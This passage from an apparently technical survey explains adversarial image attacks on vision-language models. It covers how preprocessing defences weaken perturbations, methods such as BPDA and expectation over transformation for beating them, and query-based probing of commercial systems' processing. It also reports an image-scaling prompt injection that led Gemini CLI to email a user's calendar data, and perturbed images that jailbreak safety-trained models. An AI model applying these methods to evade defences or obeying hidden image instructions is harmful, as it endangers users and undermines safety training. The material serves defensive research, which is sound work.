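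The simplest method is nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one original pixel for each pixel of the result and ignores the rest. Going from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side keeps

$$\frac{224^2}{1{,}024^2} = \frac{50{,}176}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 4.8\%$$

of the pixels. The model never sees the other 95.2%, however carefully the attacker chose them.

Coarse perturbations survive this better than fine ones. The copied pixels are four or five apart. If the perturbation brightens an area of wall 50 pixels wide, about 11 copied pixels in each row fall inside that area, so the small image has the same bright area. If the perturbation instead alternates between +16 and −16 from one pixel to the next, the copied pixels pick up an irregular mixture of the two, which destroys the pattern the attacker computed.

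Most other methods take a weighted average of nearby pixels. If $W_{ji}$ is the weight of original pixel $i$ in new pixel $j$, then the resized image is $Wx$, and

$$W(x + \delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W\delta)_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\,\delta_i, \qquad \sum_i W_{ji} = 1$$

In other words, resizing acts on the perturbation exactly as it would if the perturbation were a picture of its own. (Rounding the result to whole numbers breaks this slightly.)

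Each new pixel in the example covers about $(1{,}024/224)^2 \approx 20.9$ old ones. If the perturbation raises all of them by 16, their average also rises by 16, and the change comes through at full strength. If it raises or lowers each one by 16 at random, most of the changes cancel. With equal weights, the typical change in the average is

$$\frac{16}{\sqrt{20.9}} \approx 3.5$$

A regular checkerboard would cancel almost completely. A row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 pairs of light and dark stripes, so stripes narrower than about 4.6 pixels in the original either average out or turn into a false, coarser pattern (aliasing).

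### Compressing an image

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 standard patterns, ranging from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient $c$, which is the amount of that pattern in the block. To save space, JPEG divides the coefficient by a quantisation step $q$ and rounds the answer. Decoding multiplies by $q$ again:

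$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{c}{q}\right)$$

With a step of 10, a coefficient of 41 becomes 4.1, which rounds to 4 and decodes to 40. If a perturbation adds 3, the coefficient is 44 and still decodes to 40, so the perturbation has no effect. If it adds 5, the coefficient is 46 and decodes to 50, so compression has doubled the change from 5 to 10.

JPEG erases changes that don't reach the next rounding boundary (45 in this case) and enlarges some of those that cross it, so it doesn't weaken every perturbation.

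Fine patterns usually have larger steps, because people are less likely to notice when JPEG alters them. In common software's tables at a quality setting of 75, the brightness step is 8 for the flat tone and 50 for the finest pattern. Raising all 64 pixels in a block by 16 moves the flat-tone coefficient by 128, or 16 steps, so rounding hardly affects the change. Random changes of +16 and −16 are spread over all 64 patterns and move each coefficient by only about 16. In an ordinary photograph, the finest pattern's coefficient is often close to zero and would have to move by 25 to round to anything else, so it usually rounds back to zero.

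This disrupts noise more than it disrupts recent attacks. The successful perturbations described earlier contain recognisable shapes from the target picture, which are much coarser than noise.

### Six defences on commercial models

Jia and colleagues tested six kinds of additional processing against three attacks, using 100 pairs of photographs on each of six commercial models. They could not install anything inside those models, so the processing had to come before whatever the companies do themselves. These are average success rates, with the relative loss in brackets:

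| Processing | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack | M-Attack-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% | 63.8% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.3% (−6%) | 64.0% (−7%) | 55.7% (−13%) |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% (−9%) | 60.5% (−12%) | 50.8% (−20%) |
| Total-variation minimisation | 73.7% (−14%) | 56.7% (−18%) | 49.5% (−22%) |
| ComDefend | 61.8% (−28%) | 39.3% (−43%) | 37.0% (−42%) |
| Median filter | 60.5% (−29%) | 38.2% (−45%) | 34.3% (−46%) |
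| DISCO | 58.7% (−31%) | 38.2% (−45%) | 29.7% (−53%) |

JPEG did the least, as the arithmetic above would suggest for perturbations with coarse structure.

Reducing the number of colour levels usually doesn't remove a change that uses the full perturbation budget, typically 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. The defence stores each colour value in 4 bits instead of 8, which leaves 16 levels. If these are evenly spaced, they are 17 steps apart. For 16 of every 17 starting values, adding 16 makes the value round one level higher than it would have, so the change grows from 16 to 17. Smaller changes disappear more often.

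The median filter replaces each value with the median of the nine values in the 3 × 3 square centered on it. Suppose all nine values are 100. If four of them are raised to 116, the median is still 100, but if five are raised, it becomes 116. The filter therefore removes isolated changes completely but preserves a change that covers a larger area, except at its edges.

Total-variation minimisation, in its usual form, discards some pixels at random and rebuilds the image as smoothly as possible:

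$$\min_z \; \|m \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

$x$ is the uploaded image, $z$ is the rebuilt image, and $m$ is 1 for pixels the defence keeps and 0 for those it discards. $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness matters compared with staying close to the upload.

ComDefend and DISCO are learned purifiers, neural networks trained to remove perturbations while keeping the picture. ComDefend compresses the image into a compact code and reconstructs it, while DISCO predicts a clean colour for each pixel from the area around it. DISCO had the largest effect on IAU-FOA, but it beat the median filter, which takes only a few lines of code, by just 1.8 points, or about 11 of the 600 attempts.

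M-Attack-v2 lost a larger share of its successes than IAU-FOA under every defence, and DISCO cut M-Attack-v2's success rate by more than half. Local matching and colour variation may make IAU-FOA's perturbations more robust. Its images may also score further above the 0.5 success threshold before a defence is applied. An image that would have scored 0.8 can lose more and still succeed than one that would have scored 0.55. The success rates don't distinguish between these two explanations.

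A model can still describe an image vaguely or wrongly when an attack fails, so a lower attack success rate doesn't mean that the model recovered.

None of the three attacks was tuned to these defences. IAU-FOA's variations in brightness and colour don't imitate blurring, rounding or compression, so the figures apply to attackers who ignore the processing. For comparison, a single preprocessing step can make query-based attacks up to seven times less effective. An attacker who knows about a purifier can design the perturbation to survive it, so 58.7% is not an upper limit.

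Image size may matter too. A filter with a 3 × 3 window spans 1.3% of the width of a 224-pixel-wide photograph but only 0.15% of the width of a 2,048-pixel upload. On the larger image, the same filter would probably do much less to a perturbation made of larger shapes.

### The cost to ordinary images

A company could make more attacks fail by heavily blurring every image, but its models would then perform worse on ordinary images. It is hard to find out how much worse. Jia and colleagues' comparison of defences measures only the effect on attacks, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 or Claude describes an ordinary photograph after DISCO or a median filter has processed it.

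The companies mostly give warnings instead of measurements. Anthropic cautions that JPEG compression can harm performance, especially when repeated, and that heavy compression can make text difficult to read. OpenAI recommends its full-size setting for reading text, finding small objects and operating a computer from screenshots. For documents, Google says that quality typically stops improving at 560 tokens and that going to 1,120 rarely helps with reading standard ones. This suggests that moderate downscaling has little effect on how well a model reads a typical page of text, although Google gives no accuracy figures.

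Resizing damages small text for the same reason it damages fine perturbations. Take a black letter on white paper, with strokes two pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel image. At 224 pixels, each stroke is about 0.44 pixels wide. Averaging mixes it with the paper, so a black line with a value of 0 becomes a grey one with a value of about 143. A narrower or fainter stroke would nearly vanish. The effect of resizing depends only on how fine a pattern is, so it weakens small print along with small perturbations. Learned purifiers are meant to separate the two based on what ordinary pictures look like, but they can still remove real detail that looks unusual.

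### When shrinking reveals a different picture

Resizing also creates a weakness of its own. A 1,024-pixel square image has about 21 pixels for every pixel of its 224-pixel copy, so an enormous number of large images shrink to exactly the same small one, and some of them look nothing like it. Nearest-neighbour resizing, for example, copies only 4.8% of the large image's pixels. Those pixels could form one picture while the rest show another. At full size, a person would see the second picture with a scattering of odd dots.

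Methods that average pixels make this harder but don't rule it out, because they rarely weight all pixels equally. Bicubic resizing, for instance, can calculate each new pixel from 16 old ones, some of which have far more influence than others.

In an image-scaling attack, the model can correctly describe the image it received, but shrinking has made that image different from the one the user saw. The attacker needs a good idea of how the system shrinks images and to what size, but doesn't need a surrogate model or any knowledge of the encoder.

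Researchers first used image-scaling attacks mainly against older vision systems that required every image to be the same size. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that they also work on commercial products built around VLMs. The security company hid instructions in images as text that became readable only after downscaling. The attack worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio (Google's workspace for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, a non-Google product.

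The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, the command-line interface for Gemini. A user uploaded a harmless-looking image, and instructions hidden in it led the system to email the user's calendar data to an attacker. Gemini CLI did not show the user the shrunken image. The connected tools could act without asking the user, so the theft depended on that permission as much as on the resizing.

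This is indirect prompt injection, not a transferred perturbation, but it shows that a company gets little protection from keeping its resizing method secret. An attack has to suit the particular version of the method, which varies between software libraries even under the same name. Trail of Bits could usually identify the version from how a system distorted test patterns. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk on the same research, extended the idea to other kinds of preprocessing, including audio.

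*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) describes query-based attacks that jointly target the resizing and the model behind it, using only the system's final decisions. Most existing defences against scaling attacks failed to stop them. Ordinary query-based attacks also became significantly more effective when they exploited the resizing, and a commercial image-analysis service was also vulnerable.

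The nearest-neighbour example suggests why. An attacker who changes only the copied pixels by 16 gives the model the same input as one who changes every pixel by 16. Measured over the full-size image by the $\ell_2$ norm, though, the first perturbation is only

$$\sqrt{0.048} \approx 22\%$$

as large as the second. A defence that looks for a completely different picture after shrinking would probably find little, since the small copy has to differ from the expected one only by a perturbation.

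Trail of Bits advises companies to stop downscaling images and limit the dimensions of uploads, rather than try to pick the safest resizing method. OpenAI's default for GPT-6 Astra comes close to this, as does Anthropic's option to reject oversized images, although both companies recommend these settings for tasks that need exact positions in an image. But without downscaling, an ordinary perturbation on a large image reaches the model without the blurring that might have destroyed it.

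If a system has to resize images, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the image the model will receive. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original instead. A preview would expose hidden writing, but it wouldn't help much against a misdescription attack, whose perturbation is hard to see at any size. The firm's strongest recommendation is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

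## How can an attack allow for processing it cannot differentiate?

The six defences in Jia and colleagues' test reduced IAU-FOA's successes by 6 to 31%, but the attack was not designed to account for any of them. An attacker could put a copy of the processing in front of the surrogate model and optimize the perturbation through both. However, most processing includes a non-differentiable step, usually rounding, which gives the optimizer no useful gradient.

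### Why rounding has no gradient

In the earlier JPEG example, with a quantisation step of 10, a coefficient $c$ of 41 decodes to $\hat{c} = 40$. So does any coefficient slightly above or below 41, which makes the slope zero:

$$\frac{d\hat{c}}{dc} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{\hat{c}(41+h) - \hat{c}(41)}{h} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{40 - 40}{h} = 0$$

The same is true everywhere except at boundaries such as 45, where the result jumps from 40 to 50 and the slope is undefined.

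An optimizer finds the gradient of a chain of operations by multiplying their slopes. If $J$ is the attack's score, then

$$\frac{dJ}{dc} = \frac{dJ}{d\hat{c}} \times \frac{d\hat{c}}{dc} = \frac{dJ}{d\hat{c}} \times 0 = 0$$

If one processing step has a gradient of zero, it cancels the entire gradient from the surrogate model. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured a gradient of exactly zero for every pixel through standard JPEG. The test covered only four images, but the result follows mathematically for any image.

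### The real operation forwards, a smooth one backwards

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the usual solution, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which turns the image into a score, and a backward pass, which works back from the score to the pixels. BPDA runs the real operation in the forward pass and replaces it with a similar smooth function only in the backward pass.

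If the processing $g$ leaves a picture looking much the same, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest replacement is a function that changes nothing and has a slope of 1. Then

$$\nabla_x J(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z J(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

This special case is the straight-through estimator. Suppose an attacker wants the coefficient of 41 to decode to 50. The score is $J = -(\hat{c} - 50)^2$, and each step moves $c$ by 3 in the direction of the gradient.

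| Step | Coefficient $c$ | Decoded value $\hat{c}$ | Score | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 40 | −100 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 44 | 40 | −100 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 0, the forward pass divides 41 by 10, rounds 4.1 to 4 and decodes it to 40. The slope of the score there is $-2(40 - 50) = 20$. The backward pass multiplies this by 1 instead of 0, so the coefficient moves up. The first move leaves the decoded value at 40, but the second crosses the rounding boundary at 45. With the true gradient, the coefficient would have stayed at 41.

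Using the smooth replacement in both passes would be simpler, but it would mislead the attacker. After the first move, the score would appear to improve greatly, to $-(44-50)^2 = -36$, while real JPEG would still return 40. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that this shortcut either failed completely or was many times less effective.

An attack that uses BPDA often needs more steps because each gradient is only approximate. It also wastes part of the perturbation if the perturbation budget lets the coefficient rise only to 44, because BPDA keeps pushing the coefficient towards a boundary it can't reach.

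### Averaging over random processing

Some processing is random, or might as well be because the attacker doesn't know the settings. For this, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a range $T$ of possible transformations and maximises the average score across it. With the usual budget, the objective is

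$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[J(t(x+\delta))\big]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $K$ random samples at each step:

$$\nabla_\delta \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[J(t(x+\delta))\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\delta J(t_k(x+\delta))$$

M-Attack averages over random crops in this way, and IAU-FOA averages over colour changes, although their designers chose these changes to improve transfer, not to imitate any company's processing.

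The 2017 study altered 1,000 images and put each through 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. The researchers also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. An attacker with a fixed budget therefore can't prepare for everything.

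### Imitating JPEG

Another option is to build a version of JPEG that has useful gradients. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced rounding with

$$r(u) = \lfloor u \rceil + (u - \lfloor u \rceil)^3, \qquad r'(u) = 3\,(u - \lfloor u \rceil)^2$$

where $\lfloor u \rceil$ is the nearest whole number to $u$. The coefficient of 41 gives $u = 4.1$, which becomes 4.001 instead of 4, with a slope of 0.03. A coefficient of 44 becomes 4.064 and has a slope of 0.48, sixteen times as steep. The optimizer therefore gives more weight to coefficients near a boundary, which need the smallest push to cross it. The straight-through estimator gives both a slope of 1.

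Shin and Song attacked an image classifier they had full access to, with a budget of 7/255. The table shows how often the classifier gave the label they had chosen at different JPEG quality settings (lower means stronger compression).

| Attack allowed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
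| All four settings | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

An attack tuned to the wrong JPEG setting did nearly as badly as one that ignored compression. The attack tuned to quality 25, for example, almost never worked on uncompressed images. An attack tuned to all four settings lost only 2 points on uncompressed images, and at quality 25 it did better than the attack tuned to that setting alone.

The unprepared attack lost far more to compression than recent attacks on VLMs do. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced its success rate from 99.2% to 9.6%, while IAU-FOA lost only 6% of its successes on commercial models at the same quality. IAU-FOA's larger perturbation budget and coarser perturbations both help it survive compression, so imitating JPEG would help such an attack much less.

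The quality of the imitation also matters. Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable JPEG*, point out that earlier imitations left out some of the rounding and limits in the real format. Their own version was on average 3.47 decibels closer to real JPEG than the best earlier one, with less than half the squared error. With strong compression the gain reached 9.51 decibels, leaving about a ninth of the squared error.

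An attack can also combine these methods. Fardin and colleagues alter portraits to stop people from training deepfake generators on them, and their optimization uses straight-through JPEG along with random blurring, flipping and cropping. They start with light compression and gradually strengthen it, because strong compression at the start made the optimization unstable.

### Defences that only hid their gradients

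In 2018 many proposed defences seemed to resist attackers with full access to the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which keep the attacker from finding a useful gradient but leave the model vulnerable. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these defences completely and the seventh partly.

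A defence can obfuscate gradients in different ways. Rounding and similar steps remove them, and the researchers used BPDA against these. Random processing makes each gradient unreliable, so they used EOT. Very long chains of computation make gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control, so they either rewrote the problem to avoid the long chain or used BPDA to skip over it.

These are the results for four of the defences:

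| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Input transformations, such as JPEG | over 60% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

The input transformations included JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and total-variation minimisation, all of which Jia and colleagues later tested on commercial VLMs. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. PixelDefend is a learned purifier, which the attack bypassed without computing its gradient.

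The random resizing defence rescaled each 299-pixel-square image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position on a 331-pixel-square canvas. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position, and the defence's developers had dismissed an attack on a larger choice of random patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT only needs to sample a few combinations at each step. It reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack had to work ten times out of ten to count as successful.

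Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One large step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks without access to the model work better than attacks with it.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring success to 100%.
- Random guessing finds adversarial images that gradients miss.
- A larger budget doesn't help.

Other researchers began to treat a defence as safe if it lacked these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that the signs don't cover every case, so passing the test is only weak evidence that a defence is safe.

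The second sign matters most for commercial systems. A transfer attack computes its gradients on a surrogate, so hiding the target's gradients doesn't stop it. When a model was defended with thermometer encoding and training on adversarial images, the developers' full-access attack left accuracy at 80%, but images transferred from another model reduced it to 67%. Processing protects a commercial VLM from transferred images only to the extent that it damages the perturbation.

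### What processing costs a query-based attack

Query-based attacks don't need gradients from the target, but processing can still make them much weaker. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) tested attacks that receive only a label for each query. Such an attack typically starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it closer to the original image, using queries to check that the label is still wrong.

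The attacks targeted ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and could send 5,000 queries per image. The researchers measured perturbations by their $\ell_2$ size, with colour values from 0 to 1. A smaller perturbation means a stronger attack. In the paper's main comparison, the average size was 3.7 for the classifier alone and 28.5 when one processing step, nearest-neighbour resizing, first reduced the images from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side.

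The 28.5 comes from the attack's default settings. With the best settings the researchers found, the same attack needed 16.5, or about 4.6 times as much as the 3.6 it needed without resizing. Nearly all of this is wasted effort. The large image has 20.9 times as many pixels as the small one, and the attack changes all of them without knowing which ones count. Since $\ell_2$ size grows with the square root of the number of changed pixels, the expected penalty is

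$$\sqrt{20.9} \approx 4.6$$

The researchers then gave the attack knowledge of the processing. These are the average perturbation sizes with tuned settings:

| Processing | Attack unaware of it | Attack aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resize, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
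| 4-bit colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| A learned compressor | 25.1 | 15.8 |

When the attacker knew the processing, the attack regained its full strength against cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, and most of its strength against other kinds of resizing. With JPEG, it needed a smaller change to the image than with no processing, perhaps because JPEG enlarges some small changes that cross a rounding boundary. The attack recovered least against the learned compressor.

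Knowing the processing steps also offset only part of their effect when the researchers chained several together, as commercial systems do. For a different attack, which aimed for a particular wrong label, resizing, cropping and JPEG compression together raised the perturbation size from 19.1 to 283.1. Knowing all three steps reduced it only to 153.7.

### Undoing a resize with the pseudo-inverse

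To get around resizing, the attacker first shrinks the image to the model's own size and attacks the small version, which the system then leaves alone. This produces a small adversarial image that differs from the original small image by $d$. The remaining problem is to find the smallest change $\delta$ to the full-size image that shrinks to exactly $d$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad M\delta = d$$

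$M$ is the matrix of resizing weights. Many changes satisfy the condition because the large image has more pixels. Any of them splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$\delta = M^\top \lambda + n, \qquad Mn = 0$$

The part $n$ disappears when the image shrinks, so it adds size without having any effect. The best choice is $n = 0$. Substituting what is left into the condition gives $MM^\top \lambda = d$, and therefore

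$$\delta^* = M^\top (MM^\top)^{-1} d = M^+ d$$

$M^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$.

Suppose resizing shrinks two full-size pixels to one, and that pixel has to rise by 8. If resizing copies the first pixel, then $M = (1, 0)$ and the smallest change that works is $\delta^* = (8, 0)$, with a size of 8. If it averages the two, then $M = (\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, $MM^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\delta^* = (8, 8)$, with a size of 11.3. Raising only the first pixel by 16 would also work in the averaging case, but that change is larger, with a size of 16.

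This explains why bilinear resizing left the attack somewhat weaker. Each new pixel is a weighted average of four old ones. Equal weights would double the size of the smallest change, and putting all the weight on one pixel would not increase it, so the size should fall between 3.6 and 7.2. The measured value was 6.0.

### Why quantisation needs another method

Quantisation, which rounds values to a limited set of levels, has no matrix to invert. With 4-bit colour, evenly spaced levels are 17 steps apart, so every value from 94 to 110 becomes 102. An attack that tries 105 instead of 102 wastes a query, because the answer is the same. Attacking the processed image directly doesn't help, because the attack depends on small steps and each colour channel has only 16 possible values. After resizing, by contrast, the smaller image can still be changed gradually.

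Sitawarin and colleagues instead keep the attack in the original image and change how it learns from its queries. A standard attack adds random changes $u_1, \dots, u_B$ to the image, scaled by $\alpha$, and checks which ones get the label it wants. Let $\phi_b$ be 1 if change $b$ succeeds and −1 if it doesn't. The modified attack estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\, u'_b, \qquad u'_b = \frac{t(x + \alpha u_b) - t(x)}{\|t(x + \alpha u_b) - t(x)\|_2}$$

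where $t$ is the processing. The standard method would use $u_b$, the change the attacker made, while this one uses $u'_b$, the change that remained after processing. If a query moves one value from 102 to 105 and rounding reverses it, that value gets no credit for the result. The attack then carries the estimate back to the original image through a differentiable approximation, such as Shin and Song's version of JPEG.

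### Identifying the processing

All of this requires knowing the processing, which the attacker can find out by guessing and checking. The attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two images that get different labels but differ by only one step in one colour value of one pixel. Almost any further change is likely to give both images the same label.

Next, the attacker guesses a method, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alters both images in ways that this method would erase. If the guess is right, the model receives the same inputs as before, so the labels can't change. If it's wrong, at least one label will probably change.

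Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on public classifiers hosted on Hugging Face, where they could usually check the answer against published settings. Finding an unknown crop took 52 queries on average, and finding a JPEG quality setting took 70. Finding a resize took 632 if the output could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels, but about 49 if the attacker considered only common sizes. The attacker has to do this only once and can reuse the answer for every image. But the method can only identify processing that is on the attacker's list.

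### Does this carry over to commercial vision-language models?

The penalty for resizing doesn't apply directly to transfer attacks on VLMs. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the total size of a perturbation, which included changes to pixels the system ignored. Transfer attacks on VLMs usually limit only the largest change to any colour value, so changing a pixel that the system discards doesn't reduce how much the attack can change the others.

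Transfer attackers can also avoid most resizing by uploading small images, such as the 224-pixel photographs in Jia and colleagues' test. That test therefore resembles an attack on the small image, without enlarging it again afterward.

Guessing and checking is harder with a VLM because it returns only text, which can vary even when the input doesn't. On a social network, by contrast, an attacker can download the processed picture and examine it. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) describes using data to choose the JPEG quality setting for imitating such a network.

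Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, found another way to identify part of a commercial VLM's processing. They showed models a 6 × 6 grid of coloured squares and asked for its size. When the squares' edges line up with those of the encoder's patches, each patch contains a single colour, so the model often miscounts. Accuracy dropped for Claude 3.7 and 4.5 when the squares' width was a multiple of 14 pixels, and for GPT-4.1-mini when it was a multiple of 16.

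GPT-4o showed no regular pattern at first, which suggested that it resized every image to a fixed size. The researchers then placed the grid in the corner of a larger black square, $L$ pixels wide. If the system resizes this to $S$ pixels and uses patches $P$ pixels wide, accuracy should drop whenever the width of a grid square is a multiple of

$$T = \frac{PL}{S}$$

With a black square of $L = 448$ pixels, the drops came every 14 pixels, so $S/P = 448/14 = 32$. At that ratio, drops should come every 15, 16 and 17 pixels for squares of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and the researchers found that they did. To find $S$ itself, they resized images themselves and checked which size changed GPT-4o's answers least. It was 512 pixels, by a clear margin, which makes each patch $512/32 = 16$ pixels wide.

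These results fit what the companies disclose. OpenAI bases GPT-4o's prices on 512-pixel tiles. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish patch sizes of 32 and 28 pixels, exactly double those Hu and colleagues inferred. Each published patch may combine four smaller ones, but that is only a guess, since the inferred sizes come from older models.

A full set of tests took about 48,000 queries, though 8,000 were enough to see the pattern, at a cost of roughly \$10 to \$50. Sitawarin and colleagues needed only a few hundred queries. The tests also reveal sizes but not the formula for blending pixels. Trail of Bits could usually identify the resizing method in its tests of Gemini and other products, so the two kinds of probing complement each other.

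Hu and colleagues' attack also appears to be the only published transfer attack on VLMs that explicitly models a particular commercial system's processing. Other papers usually test processing afterwards, as a possible defence. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), for example, reports an average success rate of about 29% after JPEG compression, which the attack was not designed to allow for.

Hu and colleagues wanted an image that would mislead one model and spare another. If $\pi_A$ is the target's processing and $\pi_B$ is the other model's, they solve

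$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\ell_i\big(f_i(a(\pi_A(x+\delta)))\big) - 0.5\,\ell_i\big(f_i(a(\pi_B(x+\delta)))\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_i$ is a surrogate, $a$ is a random change such as a crop, and $\ell_i$ is a loss that falls as the attack improves. The first term makes the attack work after the target's processing, and the second makes it fail after the other model's processing. They tested 1,000 images with a budget of 8/255, half the usual size, and counted an attack as successful when the model named the chosen object.

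| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the processing | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Aimed at GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Aimed at Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

The new attack, which modelled the processing, did better by 8 points on GPT-4o and 5 points on Claude 3.7. It also had to leave the other model unaffected, which may have used up some of the budget, so the gain from modelling the processing alone could be larger.

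Even so, processing doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle on Claude 3.7. When Zhao and colleagues attacked the same model with the usual budget and a looser definition of success, switching to surrogates with larger patches raised the success rate from 6% to 70%. That suggests an attacker would have gained much more from choosing better surrogates than from learning how Claude resized images.

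## Does safety training protect against adversarial images?

Unlike filters and preprocessing, safety training changes the VLM itself, teaching it to refuse harmful requests. This gives the VLM some protection against jailbreak images but very little against misdescription attacks.

### What RLHF rewards

RLHF relies on a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ to predict which answers people will prefer. For an image $x$, a request $p$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the usual formula is

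$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,p,y_1) - r(x,p,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference to a probability. If a refusal scores 2 and a harmful answer scores −1, the formula predicts that people will choose the refusal 95% of the time. The developer then trains the VLM, written $\pi$, on this objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,p)\sim D,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,p,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

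The first term is the average score of the VLM's answers. The second is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving too far from the original model $\pi_0$. $D$ is the collection of images and requests used in training. The developer rewards good behaviour only on $D$, so behaviour on any other input depends on how well the training generalises.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog to make a VLM see a car, and a user asks what the picture shows. The request is harmless, so there is nothing to refuse. If the attack works well, the encoder $f$ also gives the language model nearly the same vectors as it would for a real car:

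$$f(x_{dog}+\delta) \approx f(x_{car}) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \pi\big(y \mid f(x_{dog}+\delta),\, p\big) \approx \pi\big(y \mid f(x_{car}),\, p\big)$$

If the language model receives the same vectors for an adversarial image of a dog as for a photo of a car, it can't label one "dog" and the other "car". Rewarding it for describing real cars correctly also reinforces the wrong answer for the dog.

Real attacks leave some difference between the two sets of vectors, which a developer could try to exploit. A rater who saw the dog and read "a car" would mark the answer down, so RLHF on perturbed photographs might teach a VLM to notice them. But this would be a form of adversarial training, which means training on attacks, and a model can learn to refuse dangerous requests without seeing any perturbed images. Companies don't publish their full training data, so some may already include such images.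 If they do, it hasn't been enough to stop these attacks, since IAU-FOA still succeeded on 82% of image pairs with Claude Opus 4.8.

### Steering a safety-trained model through the image

Refusal training is aimed at the right problem for jailbreak images, but in 2023 researchers with full access to VLMs found it easy to overcome. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the text attacks of the time were too weak to reliably break safety-trained language models. The researchers then used brute force to find working inputs that those attacks had missed, so the attacks' failure did not prove that the models were safe. When they perturbed images instead, they could easily make VLMs produce harmful text. Xiangyu Qi and co-authors reached a similar result the same year. A survey, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), links both findings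 to the enormous number of possible images.

A rough calculation shows how much room an image gives the attacker. Suppose refusal training lowers the probability that a model begins a harmful answer from 50% to about 1 in 10,000. The logarithm of the odds then falls by about 9.2, and a perturbation has to raise it by the same amount to undo the training. With the usual budget and a 224 × 224 image, the approximation from the first section gives a maximum increase of

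$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \frac{16}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times \overline{|g|} \approx 9{,}445\,\overline{|g|}$$

where $\overline{|g|}$ is the average size of the gradient, with colour values from 0 to 1. An average of only 0.001 is enough. For comparison, NVIDIA's traffic-light attack raised the log-odds of "go" over "stop" by 9.4 between steps 4 and 20. A full harmful answer is harder to produce than one word, but the attacker can optimize for all of its words together.

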